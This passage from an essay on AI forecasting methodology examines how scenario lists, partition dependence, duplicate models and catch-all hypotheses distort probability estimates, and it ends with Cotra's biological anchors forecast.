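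Another rule excludes futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it left this combination out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is a good reason when planning, but the exclusion would badly distort a forecast. Suppose powerful downloadable models have a 50 percent chance of appearing, and large-scale misuse follows in 20 percent of those cases. The excluded futures then have a probability of 40 percent. Rescaling the remaining 60 percent to sum to 100 raises the probability of large-scale misuse through such models from 10 to 17 percent. Worse, it raises the probability that these models lead to such misuse, if they appear, from 20 to 100 percent.

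A third rule excludes futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless an international agreement exists. This rule is hard to interpret because CFG defines the narrow lead as less than a year in its list of parameters, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Under the first definition the rule is sensible, since no American developer could be a year ahead of everyone else. Under the second, it excludes the perfectly possible future in which one American company is far ahead.

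CFG grouped what survived into about ten storylines, partly to avoid overwhelming readers, and then revised them with outside experts. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It introduces them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. These two variables give only four combinations, so the five scenarios can't each have a different one.

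Each of the five scenarios has two endings. The team originally assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added a second ending, a lasting stand-off, after reviewers suggested it. A reader who weights all ten endings equally gives the arms race scenario a total weight of 0.2. Without the added ending, its weight would have been one ninth, or about 0.11. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to.

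### The OECD and UK government lists

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own list of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with two variants of each. The list draws on trends, published research and interviews with nine AI specialists. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, uses morphological analysis.

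| | CFG | OECD | UK Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 5, with 10 endings | 4, with 8 variants | 5, in 3 groups by speed of progress |
| Main basis for the list | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Speed of AI progress | Six "critical uncertainties" |
| Probabilities | Considered and rejected | None, because uncertainty is too great | Out of scope |
| Some futures left out | Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Anything outside the four broad classes and their variants | Any intervention by the UK government |

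None of these lists is suitable for averaging as it stands. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. Hobbs and colleagues say that theirs leave out some plausible futures, such as one in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stops.

The British method also shows that a list of scenarios can differ greatly from a sample of likely futures. For the original 2023 set, the office defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, such as AI capability and geopolitics, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

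All 32 combinations consist of extremes, so they leave out most intermediate futures. If each uncertainty independently had a 50 percent chance of ending up near one of its two extremes rather than in between, only about 3 percent of futures (0.5⁵) would be near any of the 32. Voting for diversity makes the list even less like a representative sample, because two similar futures compete for one place even if both are likely, while an unlikely future that resembles no other is a strong candidate. The 2026 update keeps the same general method but uses six uncertainties, each with a five-point scale. It also adds an optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, to help balance risks and opportunities, so its inclusion is not evidence that such a future is likely.

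A reader who gives every scenario the same weight will therefore get quite different forecasts from different lists. With the OECD's four scenarios, the probability that AI remains at about its late-2025 level until 2030 is 0.25. With the British list it is zero, because even the lowest level of capability on that list is well above the AI of 2026. AI has since improved so much that the OECD's stall is no longer plausible. Equal weights also wouldn't match the views of the OECD's own experts. They expected AI performance by 2030 to be mostly in line with slowing or continuing progress, although they considered a much wider range plausible. Equal weights would put half the probability on the other two scenarios.

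Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, without first agreeing how likely they are. This is reasonable for planning, but it causes problems when somebody adds weights to the list and treats the result as a forecast.

### Experiments on partition dependence

Many people's answers lean toward giving every scenario the same weight, though few people would do this deliberately. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the probability a person gives an event depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, tested it in five studies, including one on members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes helping other people assess probabilities.

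Members of a society estimated how large it would be in five years. Half of them saw a list with four ranges up to 1,000 members and one range above it. The others saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that the median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12 percent when the list had one range above 1,000 and 27 percent when it had four.

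The members might reasonably have taken the ranges as a hint about the likely answer. Another of the studies removed that possibility. Business students judged where two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, would end the year. One list had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above, and the other had one range up to 4,000 and three above. Each student used the last digit of a phone number to match the lists to the indexes, so the students knew the ranges were not a hint, but the lists still changed their answers.

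A simple model makes it possible to measure the effect. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu (2008) treat a judged probability as a mixture of the person's support for an event and an even split over the list. If an event takes up k of the n entries, then

judged probability = λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × b

where b is the person's considered belief and λ is the weight on the even split. Two lists give two equations, which is enough to solve for both unknowns. For the society's membership, 0.12 = 0.2λ + (1 − λ)b and 0.27 = 0.8λ + (1 − λ)b. Subtracting gives 0.15 = 0.6λ, so λ is 0.25 and b is about 0.09.

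| Event | As one entry | As several entries | Implied λ | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 | 9% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 | 25% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 | None |

These values of λ are rough because they compare medians from different groups of people, but the effect was clearly stronger for the index the students knew less about. They rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their median answers were exactly the even split. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and the effect was smaller but still large.

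The wording of a question can suggest a list of options even when none is written down. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two options, yes and no. The median answer was 30 percent. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would come on Sunday, which suggests seven options, the median was 15 percent.

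Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans online. They found partition dependence in most of the probability questions, though it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent effect on one of the questions or on people's choices between bets. Partition dependence seems to be real, but it may not be equally strong everywhere.

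### What a different list could do to an AI forecast

Suppose a judge's considered beliefs match the economists' average probabilities, including 0.14 for rapid progress, and λ is 0.5, as for the NASDAQ. With three scenarios on the list, the judge gives rapid progress 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.24. If rapid progress is split into "rapid" and "extremely rapid", the list has four scenarios and the judge gives those two a total of 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.32.

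The last column below shows the effect on the forecast for the made-up milestone from the opening example. Its probability is 0.05 under slow progress, 0.3 under moderate and 0.8 under rapid.

| List | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered belief, no list effect | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Three entries | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Four entries, rapid split in two | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
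| Four entries, slow split in two | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The judge learns nothing about AI between one row and the next, so Bouchard's complaint that the survey had no option below "slow" matters even if stagnation logically counts as slow. Adding such an option would probably have moved weight away from rapid progress.

We can also use the formula to estimate the economists' considered belief from their real answers. Their λ can't have been 0.5, because the even split alone would then have contributed 0.17 to the rapid scenario, more than the 0.14 they gave. With the decision analysts' λ of 0.25, their considered belief would be (0.14 − 0.083) / 0.75, or about 0.08. This is a guess at how much the list affected their answers, because measuring the effect would require giving similar economists different lists.

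### Detail and support theory

Longer descriptions can raise probabilities too. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with *support theory* (1994), in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Breaking a general description into specific parts brings evidence to mind that people would otherwise overlook, so the parts can have more support in total than the whole.

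Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American death from the previous year was due to various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58 percent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73 percent. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32 percent as a single category to 53 percent when split into three.

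The detailed answers add up to 126 percent, so at least some are wrong. Dividing them all by 1.26 brings the total to 100 percent but leaves unnatural causes at 42 percent, when fewer than 10 percent of American deaths were unnatural. Scenario weights must sum to 1, but rescaling them so that they do doesn't make them accurate.

Fox and Clemen found that splitting an option into separate entries can raise its probability even when adding detail to it doesn't. They asked about the chance that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single option didn't raise its probability, but giving each school its own entry did. People already had the obvious rivals in mind, so naming them added little, while separate entries changed the even split. Adding a scenario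 to a list can have both effects, because each new entry usually comes with its own story.

Political experts are vulnerable too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists imagined in detail how various outcomes for a country, such as Quebec seceding from Canada, could come about, and judged how likely each was. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The problem was worst among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. They could see how almost anything might happen, so they gave too many scenarios too much probability. The exercises didn't make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

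### Near-duplicate models

Weighting models equally causes the same problem, even when no psychological bias is involved. Suppose five models forecast economic growth. Three are versions of the same program and each forecast 6 percent, while two unrelated models forecast 3 and 2 percent. The average of all five is 4.6 percent, but it falls to 3.7 percent if the three versions count as one model. A research group could therefore change the combined forecast by releasing another version of its model.

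Draper's weight of 0.1 on each of ten oil models has this weakness. If two of the models had used mostly the same equations, their shared approach would have had a total weight of 0.2.

Climate researchers have this problem on a large scale because many climate models share code. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Reto Knutti and colleagues, 2017) divides each model's weight by one plus the sum of its similarity scores with the other models. An exact copy adds 1 to that sum, and a very different model adds almost nothing. Three identical models therefore each get a third of the weight that one would get alone, so together they count as one model.

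Models with similar output are not always duplicates, though. Two models can agree because they share a mistake or because separate teams both got the answer right. In the second case their agreement is evidence, and reducing their weights discards some of it. The models' code and history are often better than their output for identifying duplicates.

Splitting one consideration into several can also distort weights that aren't probabilities. Weber and colleagues (1988) asked business students how much various features of a job should count. Job security got a weight of 0.30 as a single item, but when the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the position, the two parts got 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44. Someone who weights forecasting models by a checklist of virtues could make the same mistake by listing one virtue twice.

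### Remedies

For scenarios, the equivalent of grouping duplicates is to ask for probabilities in stages. A judge first divides probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress, then divides the rapid share between its two versions. In the worked example, rapid progress stays at 0.24 however many versions it has, but the probabilities still depend on starting with three categories.

Another remedy is to ask about several lists, either by giving different people different ones or by having the same person answer more than once, and to use the differences between the answers to work out λ. In the worked example, splitting rapid in two, which takes the list from three entries to four, raises its share of the list by 1/6 and its judged probability by 1/12, so λ must be 0.5. Removing the even split then recovers the considered belief of 0.14. Merely averaging the answers doesn't help much,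 because the three lists give rapid 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20, for an average of 0.25.

The correction works perfectly here because the example follows the formula exactly, but real people's judgments won't. Clemen and Ulu developed a related correction for quantities such as prices, but had only preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. The method also requires a person's belief to stay the same between lists. If "extremely rapid" makes someone think of a real possibility they had overlooked, their probability should rise, and the correction would wrongly remove the increase.

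Forecasters can also convert every answer to a common reference list. If one survey used four entries and another used three, subtracting λ × 2/4 from the four-entry answer and adding λ × 1/3 makes the two comparable. In the example, this turns 0.32 back into 0.24. The result still contains an even split over three entries, so forecasters have to justify using three. They also need a value for λ, which ranged from 0.25 to 1 in Fox and Clemen's studies.

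*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the list still influenced untrained judges when they gave lower and upper probabilities instead of single numbers, even though a person who knows nothing could honestly answer "between 0 and 100 percent".

Betting money doesn't eliminate partition dependence either. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer (2013), whose study The Journalist's Resource summarises, tested for it in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and prices serve as probabilities. They found it in a laboratory market and in a market on basketball and football results that ran for several weeks. Prices in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races fitted the same pattern.

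Knowledge is a better-supported remedy. Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence falls as people learn more about a subject. See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2004) showed people coloured shapes on a screen and asked how often each had appeared. Those who had seen more repetitions, at a slower pace, relied less on an even split, although the effect didn't disappear. Forecasters of advanced AI can't repeatedly observe the outcomes they are forecasting, so they have to rely more on the other remedies.

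## Probability for outcomes that nobody listed

However well forecasters choose and weight their scenarios, something may happen that isn't on the list. If the weights add up to 1 and the forecasters treat the list as complete, they have given every unlisted outcome a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after data D as

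P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(D | H), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. If P(H) starts at zero, P(H | D) is zero for any data. Suppose a forecaster lists three scenarios for AI progress, all in peacetime, and a war then destroys most of the world's chip factories. The forecaster's weights would still add up to 1 across those three scenarios, with none on a wartime scenario.

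The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths, a principle known as "Cromwell's rule." One way to follow it is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is the statement that none of the listed hypotheses is true, so that the list covers everything by definition. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace this approach to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind.

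The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason for reserving some probability for outcomes that nobody listed. His *problem of unconceived alternatives* (2006) is that past scientists often failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, so today's scientists are probably doing the same. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone could rule out that light was neither particles nor waves, the two options then considered. Quantum theory later described light in a way that fits neither.

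A catch-all scenario is easy to define but hard to use. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) averages the conclusions of several views of consciousness, weighting each by its credence, and warns that its list of views is incomplete. The team considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but could not say how probable it was or what it would predict. They also thought the broader views already covered many theories that nobody has thought of yet. Broad scenarios likewise cover many outcomes that nobody has thought of.

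### How far unlisted outcomes can move a forecast

Let u be the probability that something unlisted happens, p the forecast from the list, and q the probability of the event E if something unlisted happens. Then

P(E) = (1 − u)p + uq

Since q is between 0 and 1, P(E) is between (1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u. If u = 0.15 and p is the earlier milestone forecast of 0.325, P(E) is between 0.28 and 0.43.

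This range always has width u, and that width matters most for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 under the listed scenarios, reserving 0.15 for unlisted outcomes gives a range from 0.0085 to about 0.16. Nearly all of the upper figure comes from the reserve, so the work on the listed scenarios hardly affects it.

An average has no such limit. In the growth example, the listed scenarios contribute 0.85 × 3.7, or about 3.1 percentage points, to mean growth. The overall mean would be 7.6 percent if growth in the unlisted futures averaged 30 percent, and 1.6 percent if it averaged −10 percent.

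The median is more stable. If the unlisted futures, which hold 15 percent of the probability, all have very high growth, the overall median is the 59th percentile of the listed mixture, because 0.5/0.85 = 0.59. If they all have very low growth, the listed futures supply only 0.35 of the probability below the median, which is then the 41st percentile of the listed mixture, because 0.35/0.85 = 0.41. But the overall 90th percentile has no upper limit, since the unlisted 15 percent could all have arbitrarily high growth. An incomplete list can therefore still constrain the middle of a forecast, but it constrains the extremes much less.

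### Three ways to fill the gap

A forecaster can report the range. This requires a value for u and assumes that the listed scenarios keep their relative weights, but it assumes nothing about what the unlisted futures contain. However, someone setting a budget or a price often needs a single number.

Alternatively, the forecaster can assume a wide distribution for the unlisted futures. For the milestone this means choosing q, and q = 0.5 gives 0.35. An even split between "yes" and "no" is not neutral, because it depends on how the question divides the possibilities. Setting q equal to p gives the original 0.325, so ignoring unlisted outcomes amounts to assuming that the milestone is as likely in those futures as in the listed ones.

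The forecaster can also widen every component forecast. For growth, this could mean doubling the standard deviation in each scenario. For a yes-or-no event, it could mean moving each scenario's probability 15 percent of the way towards 0.5, which again gives 0.35.

The table compares the methods at u = 0.15. The wide distribution for growth is a bell curve with a mean of 3.7 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

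| Method | Probability of the milestone | Standard deviation of growth | Probability that growth is below −10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 0.325 | 2.7 | Almost 0 |
| Report the range | 0.28 to 0.43 | No upper limit | 0 to 15% |
| Wide distribution for the remainder | 0.35 | 4.6 | 1.3% |
| Widen every component | 0.35 | 3.8 | 0.03% |

The last two methods give similar probabilities for the milestone, but their probabilities for a collapse in growth differ by a factor of nearly fifty. A forecaster who widens the components assumes that surprises will be more extreme versions of the listed scenarios. That is reasonable if the main worry is that the scenarios are too narrow, but not if it is that they omit an event such as a war.

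The 1986 oil price shows how much a wide distribution could have helped. Draper's mixture gave a probability of less than 1 percent to a price of $13 or below. Reserving 15 percent of the probability and spreading it evenly between $0 and $150 would have added 1.3 percentage points, more than doubling the probability of such a price. The total would still have been low, and the increase depends on an arbitrary upper limit. Spreading the reserve up to $300 would have halved the increase.

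### Updating with a catch-all

Suppose a forecaster gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05, and then the revenue of AI companies halves in a year. Every listed scenario gave that a probability of 0.01. If the catch-all gave it 0.1, the new probability of the catch-all is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.0145 ≈ 0.34

With the catch-all, the surprise makes the forecast less certain. If the news doesn't change the milestone's probability within any listed scenario, the range for its overall probability widens from 0.31–0.36 to 0.21–0.56. Without the catch-all, the forecaster's weights wouldn't have changed, because every listed scenario gave the event the same low probability.

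The answer depends heavily on the 0.1, which the forecaster had to make up because "none of the above" doesn't imply any particular probability for a fall in revenue. A likelihood of 0.01 would have left the catch-all at 0.05, and one of 0.5 would have raised it to 0.72.

*The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints an exchange in which Lindley and another statistician, George Barnard, disagreed about how serious this is. Barnard argued that a hypothesis has to be defined well enough to give probabilities for the data, and that a catch-all isn't. Lindley replied that the calculated probabilities compare the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that a new one can be added when somebody thinks of it. His reply works for comparing scenarios, but not for finding the overall probability of an event, which has to include the cases in which every suggestion so far is wrong.

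Forecasters can at least invent the catch-all's likelihood before they see the data. A catch-all that gives a surprising year a probability of 0.1 must give an unsurprising year 0.9, compared with 0.99 under the listed scenarios. Each unsurprising year is mild evidence against the catch-all, and ten in a row would lower its probability from 0.05 to 0.02. A forecaster who invents a high likelihood after each surprise and ignores the unsurprising years will overestimate how often the list omits what happens.

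### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose open-minded Bayesianism, a way to revise the list itself. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and one in 3,125 if it isn't.

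If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as likely as the careful one. But five positives would be unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so the inspector begins to suspect that the test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would make every test positive, so this hypothesis has a likelihood of 1.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't take the suspicion into account, because contaminated strips weren't on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a rule that moves some probability from the catch-all to the new hypothesis, as if it had been on the list from the start. The inspector then applies Bayes' rule to the old test results. The original hypotheses keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Even if contaminated strips start with 1 percent of the probability shared among the three hypotheses, they end up with 98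 percent.

Wenmackers and Romeijn, like Shimony, don't give the catch-all a number. In the *vocal* version of their method, its probability and likelihood appear in the formulas as unknown quantities. In the *silent* version, every probability is conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. They recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis comes up, switching to the vocal version to work out the new hypothesis's probability, and then switching back.

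A forecaster who knows neither u nor q cannot forecast the milestone, because its probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The forecaster can still say that slow progress is one and a half times as likely as fast progress, but not how likely either is. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only conditional beliefs, so it is more useful for revising a list of scenarios than for forecasting from one.

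Giving the catch-all a numerical probability causes a different problem, which the philosopher John Earman pointed out in 1992. Each new hypothesis has to take its probability from the catch-all's shrinking reserve. If the reserve starts at 0.15 and every new scenario takes half of what is left, the fifth gets less than 0.005, however plausible it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this only by leaving the size of the reserve unspecified.

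Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will eventually make the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit the old data perfectly. For example, "This kitchen infects exactly the first five dishes of the evening" gives the five positive tests a probability of 1, as does the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. If the two hypotheses start with the same probability, they end up equally probable.

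The paper's remedy gives a new hypothesis no credit for explaining old data. The probability of contaminated strips would then stay at 1 percent until the inspector ran another test, which seems too strict for this case. But some strictness is sensible with scenarios because, after a surprise, anyone can write a story that makes it look inevitable.

### Reasoning about possibilities one can't describe

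In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can have beliefs about a catch-all of every unlisted way the world might be, because someone would need to grasp the full set of possibilities to know what the list leaves out. They propose a *subjective catch-all*, which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects they have left out. A person can give this a probability and judge how good or bad it would be, much as a cyclist can worry about "some unusual road incident" without listing the incidents.

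The main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case they can describe and still decide against it, because nobody has tried it on the necessary scale. Suppose refusing has a value of 0, the listed cases have an average benefit of 10, and the catch-all for unlisted outcomes has a probability of 0.15. The listed cases contribute 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, so refusing makes sense only if the policymaker expects the unlisted outcomes to average worse than about −57.

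A listed scenario can also include outcomes that nobody has described. "Geoengineering causes severe smog" includes a future in which nothing else changes and futures in which the smog comes with some other effect that nobody can yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson treat the latter as a catch-all within the scenario. When a list covers everything by definition, u is zero, but surprises can still occur within each scenario and so remain part of the component forecasts. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that Karger and colleagues defined are such a list, because every future counts as the scenario it matches best.

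Steele and Stefánsson's approach gives a forecaster the single number that Wenmackers and Romeijn's can't, but its weakness is that the number depends on what the forecaster suspects. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that some people are unaware that they are missing anything, and so have no subjective catch-all. The philosopher Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the starting premise that something is wrong with ordinary catch-alls. On this view, discovering a new possibility means learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities that one's beliefs already covered.

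Researchers also disagree about what should happen to the old weights when a new possibility turns up. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether people should hold fixed everything that the discovery doesn't directly affect, as they do with ordinary evidence. In their book, they give counterexamples to the rule, used by Wenmackers and Romeijn, that old possibilities always keep their relative probabilities.

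The bounds formula can be wrong when an unlisted outcome takes most of its probability from one scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives fast, middle and slow AI progress weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and then realises that fast progress might frighten governments into a treaty that stops it. If fast progress would lead to a treaty half the time, the treaty takes 0.1 from the fast scenario and nothing from the other two. The probability of the milestone is then between 0.245 and 0.345. The formula, which shrinks all three weights in proportion, would have given 0.29 to 0.39.

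### How much to reserve

People tend to reserve too little probability for outcomes that nobody listed. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 about cars that fail to start. They showed students a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, and asked how many of every 100 failures came from each main branch. One group saw six branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of those six branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

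| Share of starting failures | Full tree | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
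| "All other" if it had absorbed the removed branches | – | 0.468 | 0.611 |

When the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed, the probability students gave to "all other problems" should have risen by 0.390. It rose by only 0.062, or 16 percent of the amount it should have. When the branches for the battery, fuel and engine were removed, it rose by 28 percent of the amount it should have. The students gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see.

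Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did better, but they still underestimated the missing causes. When the tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief, they gave "all other problems" a probability of 0.215, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 0.441. They moved about 41 percent of the missing probability into that category. The groups had only 13 and 16 people.

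These targets come from other people's answers, not repair records, so the experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which were right. A lean towards an even split can't explain the result, because "All other problems" was one of four entries on the shortened lists, and an even split would have given it 0.25, more than any of the three groups did. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested other explanations, including whether people trust a list to be complete. They found the broadest support for availability, meaning that people don't think of causes they aren't shown.

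A forecaster could try to correct for this by reserving more than feels right, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. Published forecasts mostly rely on judgement. Ajeya Cotra reserved 10 percent in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust theirs for unknown factors. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, a 2024 paper on a theory in particle physics, gives unconceived explanations a "modest probability" based on experience with similar cases. It also models optimists and pessimists, who differ in how much they reserve.

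Forecasters can sometimes use past surprises to estimate the probability of unlisted outcomes. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. That rate includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed. If the estimated probabilities of the listed causes for a typical dam added up to only 1 in 1,000, unlisted causes or underestimates of the listed ones would have to account for the remaining 1 in 430 or so.

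*Good–Turing estimation* does something similar without needing an overall failure rate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. If a sample has N observations, and N₁ of them belong to types that appear only once, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is roughly

N₁ / N

Suppose a biologist catches 200 butterflies, and 12 of them are each the only one of their species in the sample. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12/200, or 6 percent, because a butterfly picked at random from the 200 belongs to a species missing from the other 199 only if it is one of those 12.

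This method works because the biologist has many butterflies, drawn in much the same way from much the same population. Forecasters of advanced AI have a handful of loosely comparable episodes, such as the spread of electricity or the 2008 recession, and their estimate depends mostly on how they group them. If they treat every episode as unique, N₁ equals N, and the estimated probability that the next one will be new is 100 percent. If they group ten episodes into broad types and two are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 20 percent.

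Counting how often earlier scenario lists omitted the actual outcome avoids having to group the surprises, but it still requires many cases. If the outcome fell outside the list in 3 of 20 comparable exercises, the best estimate of u would be 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.38. The milestone's probability would be between 0.31 and 0.35 at the low end of that interval, and between 0.20 and 0.58 at the high end.

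The reserve, u, should also grow with the length of the forecast. If the world has a 3 percent chance each year of permanently departing from every listed scenario, u is 14 percent after five years and 53 percent after twenty-five.

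## Errors that all the scenarios share: the biological anchors forecast

An influential 2020 forecast shows how much damage can come from a *shared assumption*, an input that every component forecast uses. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to estimate when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She weighted six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take. She then turned all six into dates using much the same projections, one of which was far too slow.

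### Six estimates of the computation needed

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that AI would be somewhat less efficient and would need 10¹⁶, which is ten times as many, or one *order of magnitude* more.

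Three of her hypotheses start from that figure and calculate

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the FLOP the system uses per second of experience, and D is the number of training examples it needs, which grows with the system's size. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made separate hypotheses for short, medium and long horizons. With F = 10¹⁶, a medium horizon of 3 × 10⁴ seconds (about eight hours) and, for illustration, 10¹⁴ examples, F × H × D is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which matches her median for that hypothesis.

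| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 |
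| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 |
| None of the six | More than evolution | – | 10 |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which treats every animal as a nematode worm.

Published summaries differ on two of the weights. Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives 20 percent to the short horizon and 15 percent to the long one. A summary from the same year by the research organisation Epoch AI reverses the two. Alexander's figures are correct because they match those in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

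Cotra chose the weights by working down from the hypothesis that requires the most computation. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would need at most the computation in the evolution hypothesis, and an 80 percent chance that it would need at most the amount in the long horizon hypothesis. She then gave the three hypotheses that require the least computation a total of 35 percent and the medium horizon 30, which left 15 for the long horizon and 10 for evolution. She thought that reserving 25 percent for requirements beyond evolution would also be defensible, but she couldn't see a case for 50.

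Cotra also ruled out very low requirements. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. If that were enough for transformative AI, Cotra reasoned, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one. As Bayes' rule requires, she took this loss into account when she chose the weights.

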